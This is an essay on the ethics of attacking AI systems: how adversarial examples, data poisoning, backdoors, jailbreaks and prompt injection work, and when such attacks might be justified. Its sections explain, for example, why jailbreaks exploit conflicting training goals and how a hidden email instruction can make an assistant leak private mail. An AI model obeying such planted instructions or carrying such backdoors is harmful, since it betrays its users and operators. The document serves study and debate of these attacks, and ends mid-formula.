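# The Ethics of Adversarial Attacks, Jailbreaks and Data Poisoning Against AI Systems

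## What are adversarial examples, jailbreaks and data poisoning?

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and data poisoning are three ways of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system do something its makers did not intend. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained system produces the wrong output. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that a model learns something its maker did not intend. The field that studies these attacks, adversarial machine learning, is older than today's chatbots. By 2004, researchers were already fooling the simple classifiers in spam filters.

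People attack AI systems for different reasons. A fraudster wants a face recognition service to accept the wrong face, while a security researcher looks for the same weakness to get it fixed. An illustrator may want to spoil her pictures for companies that copy them without asking. Ethical arguments about these attacks rely on technical facts: what the attacker needs access to, whom the attack affects, and whether anyone can reverse the effect.

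Much of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It separates attacks on "predictive" systems, which classify or forecast, from attacks on "generative" systems, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may aim to make a system useless to others (an availability breakdown), to make it give wrong outputs of the attacker's choosing (an integrity violation), or to extract private information. Generative systems add the goal of misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticizes the taxonomy for giving a single attack, direct tampering with a model's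 parameters, three different identification numbers, and proposes sorting by technique instead.

### How a model comes to be, and where attacks enter

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm runs the function on many examples, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. To train a spam filter, for example, a developer might start with thousands of messages that people have labeled "spam" or "legitimate". After training, the developer deploys the model, which sorts new, unlabeled messages with its parameters fixed.

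Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through more steps. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of internet text to predict the next word or word fragment. They then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on sample answers written by people, and often add another round of training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before whatever the user types.

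Data poisoning changes a model's parameters during training, while adversarial examples and jailbreaks change only the input to a model that has already been deployed. The distinction is less clear for systems that keep learning from what their users send them, such as Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users poisoned Tay through conversation, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

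### Adversarial examples

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and y its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) that solves this problem:

maximize loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the change of size at most ε (epsilon) that makes the model's error as large as possible. The bound is meant to keep the picture looking the same to a person. Researchers measure size in several ways, most often by the largest change to any single pixel value. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use the common limit of 8/255 for small images, which lets each color value change by up to about 3% of its range. They count the attack as a success when the label the model rates most probable is no longer correct.

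Small changes to many inputs can flip a classifier's decision because their effects add up. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, and it accepts when the total is above zero and rejects when it is below. The attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the total, so all 1,000 add 5. If the total was −2, a clear rejection, it is now +3, and the classifier accepts.

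Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because changes that raise it mostly cancel changes that lower it. In this example, the typical shift would be about 0.16. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from choosing the direction of each change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that the score can shift by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays just as small. A color photograph 224 pixels square, a standard size in research, has 150,528 inputs.

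An attacker who can see a deep neural network's parameters can compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel one step in that direction. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel changed by a quarter of the full range from white to black, which is a large change, though people can still read such digits easily. Against GoogLeNet, a network that recognizes objects in photographs, changing each pixel value by 0.007 was enough to change an image's label.

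The linear explanation accounts for less about deep networks than it first seemed to. Many of these networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and the argument assumes that the original image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path between the two images crosses many pieces, more densely than paths in random directions do. The toy case proves that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not settle why deep networks fail.

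Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", extends in. For small images with 3,072 values each, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a given class. A region that fills nearly the whole space of possible images passes close to every image in it, so a small change to a picture of a truck can move it into the "cat" region. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions also withstood attacks better, as expected under this explanation, although the correlation could have other causes.

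Robustness, a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack, is separate from ordinary accuracy. One standard network in the same study labeled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none reliably once an attacker could alter them within the limit. More training data helps, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which covers 36 image classifiers and six kinds of attack, reports that the gains flatten out as the training set grows. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels helps more. In the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut one network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. This training usually sacrifices some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Stronger attacks have defeated many other proposed defenses.

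An attacker can fool a model without seeing its parameters. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box". A black-box attacker can send trial inputs and watch the answers, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 trials. The attacker can also build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the target, since adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Attacks can also use physical objects. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and put stickers on road signs that mislead a sign classifier. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) discusses a proposed attack in which a bank's image recognition reads a check as worth more than it is.

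Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that many academic attacks ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing (fake pages that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. The people who made them had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else.

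### Data poisoning

*What is AI poisoning?* (Mirjalili, 2025) compares data poisoning to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's study pile. The student learns the wrong answers along with the right ones and cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a spam filter judges each word by the share of past messages containing it that were legitimate, and a certain word has appeared in 50 messages, all of them spam. Its share is 0 out of 50, or 0%. An attacker then gets 150 messages containing the word into the training data with the label "legitimate", which raises the share to 150 out of 200, or 75%. The filter's formula still works as designed, but some of its data is now false. Real filters combine many words and correct for how common each kind of mail is, so a real attacker would need to do more than this. During the 2010s, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's filter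 in this way.

The effects of poisoning fall into three kinds, and the same filter can illustrate each of them.

- **General degradation**, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. In 2008 researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter that learned from them began to block legitimate messages, to the point where its owner might as well have switched it off.
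- **Targeted errors** affect a few chosen cases and leave the rest alone. The 150 planted messages have this effect: spam with the chosen word gets through, and the filter sorts other mail much as before.
- **A backdoor** is behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If the attacker had picked a nonsense word that no one else uses, the filter would seem normal to everybody until the attacker put that word into a message.

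Backdoors first appeared in image classifiers. In a 2017 experiment, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor attacker has to plant the data and later present the trigger. In a language model, the trigger can be a rare word or phrase, and the hidden behavior can be almost anything, including answering forbidden requests of any kind.

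General degradation is easier to detect because it shows up in the accuracy figures developers already watch, while targeted errors and backdoors may not. Mirjalili describes a study in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoned health data changed the recommended dosage by 359% for a tenth of patients.

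The attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set. Sometimes this takes an insider, but developers of large models gather text and pictures from all over the public internet, so anyone who publishes a web page may be contributing to the next model. Attackers do not always control the labels, so researchers have also developed "clean-label" poisoning, in which every planted example is correctly labeled and the harm lies in the content alone. A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 planted files can be enough to poison a model. Some artists poison their own pictures, with tools such as Nightshade, against companies that scrape them.

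The effects of data poisoning are slow to remove. A developer can delete the planted data and retrain the model, but finding a few hundred bad documents among millions is hard, and retraining a large model is expensive. If a developer detects a backdoor, deleting parts of the network or retraining on clean data may remove it. An undetected backdoor can persist through later fine-tuning, and researchers have built some that survived additional safety training.

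### Jailbreaks

A language model trained on much of the internet can produce many things its developer doesn't want it to. Fine-tuning makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, but it usually doesn't remove the underlying abilities. Developers then add filters, often separate models that check the user's request, the draft answer or both, and stop the exchange if either looks harmful.

A jailbreak therefore need not involve breaking into a computer. The attacker sends text through the same window or programming interface as any other customer, without stealing a password or exploiting a bug in the server, and the model answers in the ordinary way with output that the developer tried to withhold. Smith and Ingram recount a more conventional intrusion, in which the attackers took control of computers. In early 2024, more than 100 models on the sharing site Hugging Face turned out to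 contain malicious code that could run on the machine of whoever loaded them.

Most manual jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The first is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Training rewards the model for following instructions and staying in a requested role as well as for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker writes a request that brings these goals into conflict. The second is that safety training covers a narrower range of language than general training, so the model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form that is unlike anything it learned to refuse. Some attackers work gradually, through a conversation in which each step looks harmless. Others automate the search, using one model to propose attempts and another to judge the results, or using mathematical optimization much like that behind adversarial examples.

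Jailbreaks also differ in how widely they work. Many work only for one narrow task on one model. Universal jailbreaks unlock a wide range of blocked abilities, and some also work on other companies' models. Attackers have developed such methods on models with public parameters and then used them on commercial systems they could only query. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can also remove its refusals more directly, by fine-tuning it.

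Developers respond with more safety training, better filters and account bans. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that current models were still highly vulnerable. They added that a test covers only the attacks the testers tried, so it may understate how vulnerable a model is to someone with more time or luck.

### Prompt injection

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and the two share some techniques. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant to summarize her email. If one message contains a hidden instruction to forward her private correspondence to a stranger, perhaps in white text on a white background, the assistant might follow it.

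The weakness arises because the operator's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page or email all reach a language model in one stream, with no separate channel to mark which parts are commands and which are data. Older database software had a similar flaw, which attackers exploited by typing commands into forms that asked for a name or address. A planted instruction is more dangerous when the target is an agent, an AI system that can browse, run programs or send messages on a user's behalf, because the instruction can then lead to an action.

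In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's restrictions, whereas in a prompt injection the attacker is a third party who may never use the system, and the user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" prompt injection for users' own attempts to override an application's instructions. Reserving "prompt injection" for third-party attacks distinguishes it from jailbreaking, though one attack can involve both, since a planted instruction may use a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals.

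### The three attacks compared

| | Adversarial example | Data poisoning | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When it acts** | During use, on the altered input | During training; the effects appear later, in use | During use, within a conversation or request |
| **Access it needs** | Control over an input. Knowledge of the parameters helps, but trial queries or a substitute model can replace it | A way to get material into the training data. A backdoor also needs the trigger in a later input | The ordinary ability to send requests |
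| **How long the effect lasts** | As long as the system meets the altered input: one upload, or years for a sticker on a sign | As long as the model stays in use, and sometimes through later fine-tuning | Usually one conversation. The method can work again until the developer blocks it |
| **How easily it can be undone** | Easily for one input, which the operator can discard. The weakness in the model remains | With difficulty: the developer must find the planted data or the backdoor, then repair or retrain the model | Easily for the model, which has not changed. No one can recall information that it has already given out |

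## Is attacking an AI system wrong in itself, and what could justify it?

Most writing on AI security presumes that attackers are bad and defenders are good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classes attacks on models as misuse and attributes them to "bad actors". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes the concerns behind robustness research as "uncontroversial". This presumption fits AI less well than it fits computer security, where the owner of the machine under attack is usually the victim. Many AI systems make decisions about people who don't own them and never agreed to their use, such as loan applicants or passers-by in front of a police camera, and those people may have good reason to want a system to fail.

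### How common the presumption is

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked for the presumption in researchers' own words. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include an impact statement describing the work's likely effects on society, good and bad. Albert and colleagues searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "robust", "attack" and "poison". From the 154 matches, they picked out by hand the 91 papers about attacks on models or defenses against them, 88 of which contained an impact statement.

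The four researchers first read most of the conference's 16 "spotlight" papers and noted recurring assumptions. They turned two of these assumptions into questions, which they asked about every statement. All four answered the questions for each spotlight paper, and a random pair answered them for each of the other papers. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Assumption in the impact statement | Yes | No | Could not tell |
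|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness is a goal in itself, whatever the system is for | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| Attackers are bad and defenders are good | 38 | 8 | 42 |

The result on robustness is clearer, with seven in ten statements assuming that AI systems should resist attack. Nearly half the statements were neutral about attackers, but 38 of the other 46 portrayed them as bad, often with words like "malicious" or "malevolent".

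It is less certain how much this reveals about researchers' values. Albert and colleagues say their conclusion holds if the statements reflect what the researchers value. They may not, since the requirement was new, reviewers would judge the statements as part of the submission, and 58 of the 88 mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. The study's label for the first assumption, "final value", is also rather strong, because statements that named a use for the research mostly named self-driving cars and health care, and someone who wants robust cars so that passengers survive is treating robustness as a means. Most of the 62 statements do not address whether some AI systems might be better left easy to fool.

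Later evidence points the same way, although it measures something different. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology and found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them. Claims that the research carried no risk were more common in papers that introduced defenses. Some papers described misuse of their defense as unlikely or impossible, and at least one presented its defense as morally noble. Another warned that criminals could study its defense to get around it. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also uses the older reasoning, telling reviewers that the work looks for factors behind adversarial attacks and so should benefit society.

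Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 abstracts on AI safety, 11.3% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of those on AI ethics. Safety abstracts tended to name what the model does ("attacks", "outputs", "jailbreak"), while ethics abstracts named the people it harms. Part of this gap exists because the study's definitions assigned most work on social bias to ethics. Papers may also discuss harms that their abstracts leave out.

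Interviews give a more favorable picture of people who attack AI systems. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports 28 interviews with people who try to break language models, and defines the activity as limit-seeking and without malicious intent. Participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had come to the work through competitions or checking models against the European Union's AI Act, or because they wanted flaws fixed. People who agree to such interviews are not a representative sample of attackers, since fraudsters rarely volunteer. Still, the interviews show that the word "attacker" describes what a person does to a system and doesn't establish their motive. Interviews also give a reason for caution about impact statements. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which combines 24 interviews with an analysis of 1,154 security papers from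 2024, concludes that researchers may care deeply about ethics but write little about it in their papers.

### How a defense can do harm

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that making an AI system harder to fool can hurt the people under its control. Their main example is face recognition. Recognizing a face once took a person who knew it, but software can now do it for whole crowds, which is useful to police forces, employers and landlords. The people being filmed seldom have a say in whether the camera is there, and opting out can be difficult. When the paper appeared, Clearview AI, which had collected faces from public web pages, required people to send a picture of their government ID to opt out.

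People in this position can use attacks to protect people or gather evidence. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest so that software fails to identify the people in them. A woman who suspects that a company trained its model on her photograph can use membership inference, an attack that tests whether a given record was in the training data, and the result may give her the evidence she needs for a lawsuit. When a lender keeps its model secret, extracting the model's workings may be one of the only ways to find out whether race or gender affects its decisions. Defenses that stop criminals from using these attacks also stop people who would use them for these purposes.

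Albert and colleagues also describe how ordinary security improvements could lead to heavier surveillance. Protesters cover their faces, and the government buys software that recognizes partly covered faces. The protesters then wear clothing with adversarial patterns, and the government hardens its software with a publicly released toolkit. When the protesters switch to specially printed eyeglasses, the government starts identifying people by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces. In their 2020 paper, Albert and colleagues call this scenario "not-so-hypothetical" and cite existing methods for most of the steps. They do not document a government that went through the whole sequence, so the scenario shows how escalation could happen but not how often it does.

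In *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen reach a similar view by looking at ethics guidelines. They start from an earlier review of 84 guideline documents, which identified eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. Security is not among them and comes up only in the detailed discussion of privacy and the avoidance of harm. They conclude that security is a precondition for other values and has little claim to be a value in itself. A hospital should protect its diagnostic model because tampering could hurt patients, but that reason doesn't apply to a system that hurts people when it operates normally.

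Security can conflict with the values it usually serves. For example, methods that explain a model's decisions also make the model easier to attack. The word "security" also covers two interests. Ethics guidelines treat it as something a system's operator owes to the people the system affects, whereas operators traditionally think first of protecting their own assets. These interests often coincide, but a shop that secures its face recognition against disguises protects itself, and may harm the shoppers' interests.

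### Patients, passengers and other people who rely on AI

Robustness protects people who are neither attackers nor operators. A passenger in a self-driving car needs it to read road signs correctly, and a patient needs the data behind a dosage recommendation to be free of poisoning. Neither can inspect the system. They may also need robustness when there is no attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for studying adversarial examples: to prepare for real opponents, and to learn how badly a system can behave in the worst case. The second applies to a self-driving car even if nobody would ever try to make it crash.

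This is a strong reply to anyone who would abandon robustness research, but it doesn't show that every system ought to be robust. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that human judgment isn't robust to adversaries either, since someone can always construct a case that fools us. On this view, safety depends on how likely an attack is where the model operates, and an operator can sometimes get the same protection by keeping attackers away from the system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the drawbacks of robustness can outweigh its benefits, and lists design changes that reduce the danger without making the model robust.

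A more awkward difficulty is that, according to one of the impact statements from 2020, no method of improving robustness works only in applications with good effects. A technique that helps a car read a defaced stop sign may also help a camera recognize a masked protester, so researchers cannot easily help passengers without also helping the secret police. Companies that sell or install the systems can choose whom to supply, because they know who their customers are. Albert and colleagues therefore direct much of their advice in the 2020 paper at vendors, urging them to screen customers on human rights grounds and to refuse to harden systems against protesters for authoritarian governments. They admit that voluntary measures of this kind have struggled to restrain the trade in commercial spyware.

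### How much harm attacks had caused by 2023

The reply about patients and passengers is stronger if attacks on AI systems actually hurt people. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases, four about AI and two about cybersecurity in general, for incidents that met four conditions: a reliable report of a real event, deliberate exploitation of a weakness, demonstrable harm, and a weakness in the AI component itself. Six incidents met all four. Another 27 met three fully and the fourth in part, and most of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. The databases gave too little detail to judge 8 more.

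In one of the six, the poisoning of Tay exposed Twitter users to hate speech. In two others, people made small changes to posts or videos to get past content filters, which exposed Facebook users to false claims about COVID-19 and TikTok users to a video of a suicide. Strangers used prompt injection to take over a Twitter bot run by the site remoteli.io. Attackers who defeated the face recognition on a Chinese local government's tax system obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In the sixth, someone substituted malicious code for a component that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, depends on. That sounds like a conventional software attack, so a strict reader of the fourth condition might count only five.

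The list is small, but it supports the concern for third parties. In the Tay, Facebook and TikTok cases, the people harmed were ordinary users who had no part in the attack or in running the system.

The total is a poor guide to how common attacks were, even at the time. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that such attacks may have been rare, but also that victims may have kept quiet, reports may have gone elsewhere, and their keywords may have missed some entries. The two cybersecurity databases produced no relevant incidents. ID.me's count of people trying to fool its face check suggests that attempts were common, though attempts do not necessarily cause harm. The search also predates the widespread use of AI agents, so its numbers are weak evidence about 2026. Most of these databases exist to record harm, so a protester whose disguise worked would fall outside their purpose.

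### Whether the act itself wrongs anyone

An act can be wrong even if it does no damage, as when someone enters a house without permission and takes nothing. The philosopher Kenneth Himma raises this objection to ordinary hacking in *Hacking as Politically Motivated Digital Civil Disobedience*. He holds that an unauthorized intrusion is a trespass on someone else's computer, and that it violates the owner's property rights even if the intruder means well and the public learns something useful.

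This objection applies to some attacks on AI systems better than others. Someone who slips false records into a hospital's private database has clearly trespassed. But a man who walks past a camera in patterned eyeglasses has not entered anybody's computer, and neither has an illustrator who alters the pictures on her own website, since the AI company's software comes to her site and copies them. A jailbreak usually violates the provider's terms of use, which is closer to breaking an agreement than to trespassing. People also disagree about whether a jailbreak exploits a flaw. Tuovinen and Halunen note that one can call a bypassed safeguard a vulnerability, or say that a general-purpose model is by nature open to misuse and that its safeguards are arbitrary limits on what it can do.

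So making an AI system fail is not enough by itself to wrong someone. Attacks wrong people through trespass, a broken agreement, fraud or injury, and they involve these to very different degrees. Even trespass doesn't always settle whether an attack is wrong. In *Hacking as Politically Motivated Civil Disobedience*, a summary of the same argument, Himma accepts some politically motivated intrusions as long as they do no great harm to innocent people.

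### Six tests for an attack

Philosophers have long debated when hacking is justified. The two fullest treatments come from Himma, who is skeptical of most political hacking, and Ross Bellaby, a political theorist who defends some of it. In *An Ethical Framework for Hacking Operations*, Bellaby (2021) considers when hackers outside the government may damage or disrupt computer systems for a political cause. This literature and the professional codes of computer scientists together yield six tests, which need some adjustment for AI because Himma and Bellaby had websites and networks in mind.

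**Authorization** is permission from whoever has the right to give it, and an attacker who has it needs little further justification. The simplest example is a company hiring a team to jailbreak its own chatbot. The permission covers only what the company has the right to allow. A carmaker can invite researchers to fool its cars on a closed track, but it can't consent on behalf of other drivers on a public road.

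The computing profession has become less strict about permission. ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, used to instruct its members to use computing resources "only when authorized to do so". The current code, which ACM describes as its first update since 1992, also allows access "when compelled by the public good". In security, a white hat hacker usually works for the system's owner, a black hat is a criminal, and a gray hat breaks in uninvited to improve security. Lent and colleagues think that much research on attacking language models resembles gray hat work, because nobody has asked for it. They also report that testers customarily don't need consent for software that runs on their own machines, even if the license forbids testing, but should ask before testing a service on someone else's. By that custom, a researcher may attack a downloaded model more freely than a hosted one.

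Without permission, the **legitimacy of the target** matters. Bellaby argues that people and organizations that threaten or wrong others lose some of their usual protection from interference, and that how much they lose depends on their part in the wrong. Those who run a serious abuse may be subjected to damaging attacks, while those who merely failed to object may be subjected to a mild inconvenience at most. For AI, this means considering who operates a system and for what purpose, so a model run by fraudsters is a different target from the same model run by a clinic.

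Bellaby treats governments as a special case because protecting people is normally their job. Private individuals may step in only where a government has neglected that job or has itself become the threat. An occasional miscarriage of justice in a sound system doesn't justify stepping in, and neither does disagreement with a decision that a court reached properly.

The **aim** must be to protect somebody. Bellaby lists the interests people must secure to live any kind of good life: physical and mental integrity, autonomy, liberty and privacy. He treats defending these interests as an extension of self-defense, so a third party may also act for the person under threat. Himma likewise requires a proper motive. Since motives are hard to observe and vary within a group, Bellaby recommends judging an operation by its targets, its methods and the reasons given for it. For example, if a group claims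 to defend shoppers' privacy by attacking a store's face recognition but keeps a copy of the customer list, its stated aim doesn't explain why it kept the list.

The case for an attack also depends partly on its **necessity**. Bellaby regards hacking as an extraordinary response for when normal institutions have failed. Himma stresses how much those institutions offer in a reasonably just democracy, where people can speak, publish and vote. Someone who breaks a democratically made law also claims a larger say in it than her fellow citizens have. This is a fair point about laws, but many AI systems never came before a legislature. A person who faces an automated decision should first try an appeal, a human reviewer or an opt-out, if one exists and works in time. If none does, the case for subverting the system is much stronger.

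Bellaby's account of **proportion** has two parts. The wrong must be serious enough to warrant an attack at all, and rude comments on a message board, for instance, are not. The attack must also do less harm than good, taking into account what will continue if nobody acts. Harm to third parties counts especially heavily. Himma holds that a protester may not cause significant damage to innocent people, and adds that the limits matter more when the protester's view is deeply contested. If reasonable people disagree about whether a policy is unjust, a protester has less right to harm bystanders in order to oppose it.

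Bellaby and Himma disagree about harm that nobody can predict. Bellaby does not expect attackers to weigh unforeseen consequences. In *Targeting the innocent*, a paper on victims who strike back at hackers, Himma (2004) argues that people need adequate reason to believe that the good will significantly outweigh the harm to innocents. Someone who can't predict the effects lacks that reason and so shouldn't act. Himma's rule suits AI systems better because people who tamper with a model often know in advance that they will never learn who uses it or for what, and it would be odd if this ignorance counted in their favor.

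The sixth test is **openness**. Himma wants protesters to act openly and accept the legal consequences, because this distinguishes them from vandals and reassures a public that might otherwise feel unsafe. Bellaby lets hackers stay anonymous but asks them to publish their aims and reasons and allow others to object. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes resistance, or quietly evading an algorithm, from contestation, or making explicit demands of whoever is responsible for it. Quiet evasion may protect the person who does it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to justify the system.

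How open an attacker should be therefore depends on what they claim to be doing. Anyone who claims to act for the public, or to be engaged in civil disobedience, owes the public an explanation. But a woman hiding from a violent former husband does not have to announce that she has altered her photographs, and doing so could defeat the purpose.

An attacker who has no permission should pass all four tests of target, aim, necessity and proportion, because passing one doesn't make up for failing another. A good aim, for example, doesn't excuse an attack that causes a stranger to get the wrong medicine.

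### How reversibility and reach change the answer

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2024), a review of beneficial uses of attacks, describes adversarial attacks as neutral tools whose effects depend on context and intent. Its definition of beneficial uses requires that they not introduce new kinds of harm to society. Some techniques meet this condition more easily than others, because attacks differ in how many people they affect and whether anyone can withdraw them. Two people with the same good intentions can therefore expose very different numbers of bystanders to risk.

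An adversarial example usually affects one decision. For example, a woman might alter a photograph before uploading it to change how software reads it, and she can later replace it with the original. Such an attack can harm only a few people, so an honest person can judge in advance whether it is proportionate. An altered object in a public place is an exception. A sticker on a stop sign affects every car that reads the sign, including cars the attacker will never see, and removing the sticker doesn't reverse the harm from a collision it has already caused.

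Data poisoning is much harder to justify under the tests. A poisoned model affects all its users, some of whom may be people the poisoner would want to protect. Because the effect is so hard to undo, the poisoner has to judge beforehand, on poor information, whether the attack is proportionate and necessary. By Himma's rule about unpredictable harm, many poisoners should hold back. Narrower effects are easier to defend, since data that spoils a model's imitation of a single illustrator threatens fewer strangers than data that makes the model worse at everything. Disclosure also helps, because a developer who learns what someone planted, and where, has a better chance of removing it, while secrecy for maximum effect makes the attack harder to reverse.

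How far a jailbreak's effects spread depends mostly on what the user does afterward. If a novelist gets a chatbot to write a violent scene it had refused to write, the scene may affect no one but her. Dangerous information can spread much further, and a published method can give thousands of people the same access. The potential harm is greater still if the jailbreak is universal. The proportion test therefore has to cover what a jailbreaker extracts and what she passes on, as well as the conversation itself.

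### The same disguise on a marcher and a fraudster

Suppose a pair of printed eyeglasses prevents face recognition software from matching the wearer's face. A woman wears them on a peaceful march, where police cameras compare faces in the crowd with a database of identity photographs. A man on a list of known fraudsters wears an identical pair to open a bank account, because the bank's camera checks new customers against that list. The software performs the same computation and makes the same error in both cases. As Albert and colleagues put it in the 2020 paper, such software cannot determine whether a masked person is "a protester or a bank robber".

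Neither of them has permission, so whether their attacks are justified depends on the other tests. The bank is doing something legitimate that protects its customers, and the man wants their money. He has no protective aim for which the glasses could be necessary. His victims lose their savings to him, and he can't be open about the fraud because it works only while the bank is unaware of it.

The woman wants to keep her privacy and to take part in politics without ending up on a list, and Bellaby thinks both interests are worth defending. Tuovinen and Halunen write that confusing a system that legitimate authorities run under democratic supervision could look like a malicious act, but that a person who isn't hiding a crime can reply that she is enforcing her right to privacy and declining to let anyone collect her data. Her claim is strong if the police keep a permanent record of everyone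 who attends demonstrations, because the system itself then threatens the freedom to protest. It is weaker if a court has approved the cameras for one afternoon to find a man who has threatened to shoot into the crowd, and if the police delete every other face at once.

She also has few alternatives, because she can't opt out of a street camera, and staying at home would mean losing what she is trying to protect. As for proportion, the glasses deprive the police of one record of one peaceful person. The harm would grow if thousands of people wore them, because someone dangerous could then go unnoticed among them, and the police might respond with cameras that recognize people by their walk. Her own pair adds little to either risk.

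She can be reasonably open without giving the police her name. She and the other marchers can explain publicly why they cover their faces, which gives everyone else a chance to disagree. Himma's demand that protesters accept the legal consequences would apply only if the disguise broke a law.

Some disguises make the software mistake the wearer for a particular other person instead of finding no match. Wearing one would weaken the woman's position, because the police database might record an innocent stranger at the march, and the police might knock on the stranger's door. She could have avoided that harm by choosing a different pair of glasses.

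## May people fool the systems that watch or judge them?

People can alter what an AI system receives about them by changing how they look to a camera, editing their photographs before posting them, or adjusting the data they submit for a decision. Someone who wants privacy or fair treatment has a better case for doing this than a fraudster, but the case also depends on whether the method works. A person who relies on a disguise that fails may end up worse off than without it.

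### Glasses, hats and patterned clothing

Researchers have built several wearable disguises. Besides printed eyeglass frames, Tuovinen and Halunen mention stickers on a hat or on the face. Patterned sweatshirts interfere with the step before recognition, so the software doesn't detect a person.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues find two faults with glasses and other disguises meant to fool facial recognition in *Fawkes* (2020). The disguises are conspicuous, and their designers needed full access to the model they wanted to fool, so an update to that model could make the disguise useless. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues are more hopeful in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), because the operator has to install a system first and the wearer can then adapt to it. But the wearer seldom knows which system she is facing or whether the glasses worked. Recorded video also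 removes much of her advantage, since the police can run old footage through newer software.

### How Fawkes works

Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago that alters people's photographs instead of their faces. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called features, and pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. A company such as Clearview AI compares new pictures with named photographs it has collected from the web. Fawkes tries to spoil that collection, which makes it a form of clean-label data poisoning.

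Suppose Alice wants to post her holiday photographs. Fawkes first picks somebody whose features are very unlike hers from a public set of pictures. For each of Alice's photographs, it then looks for a small change δ, which its makers call a cloak:

minimize distance(features of the other person's picture, features of Alice's picture + δ), subject to size of δ ≤ ρ

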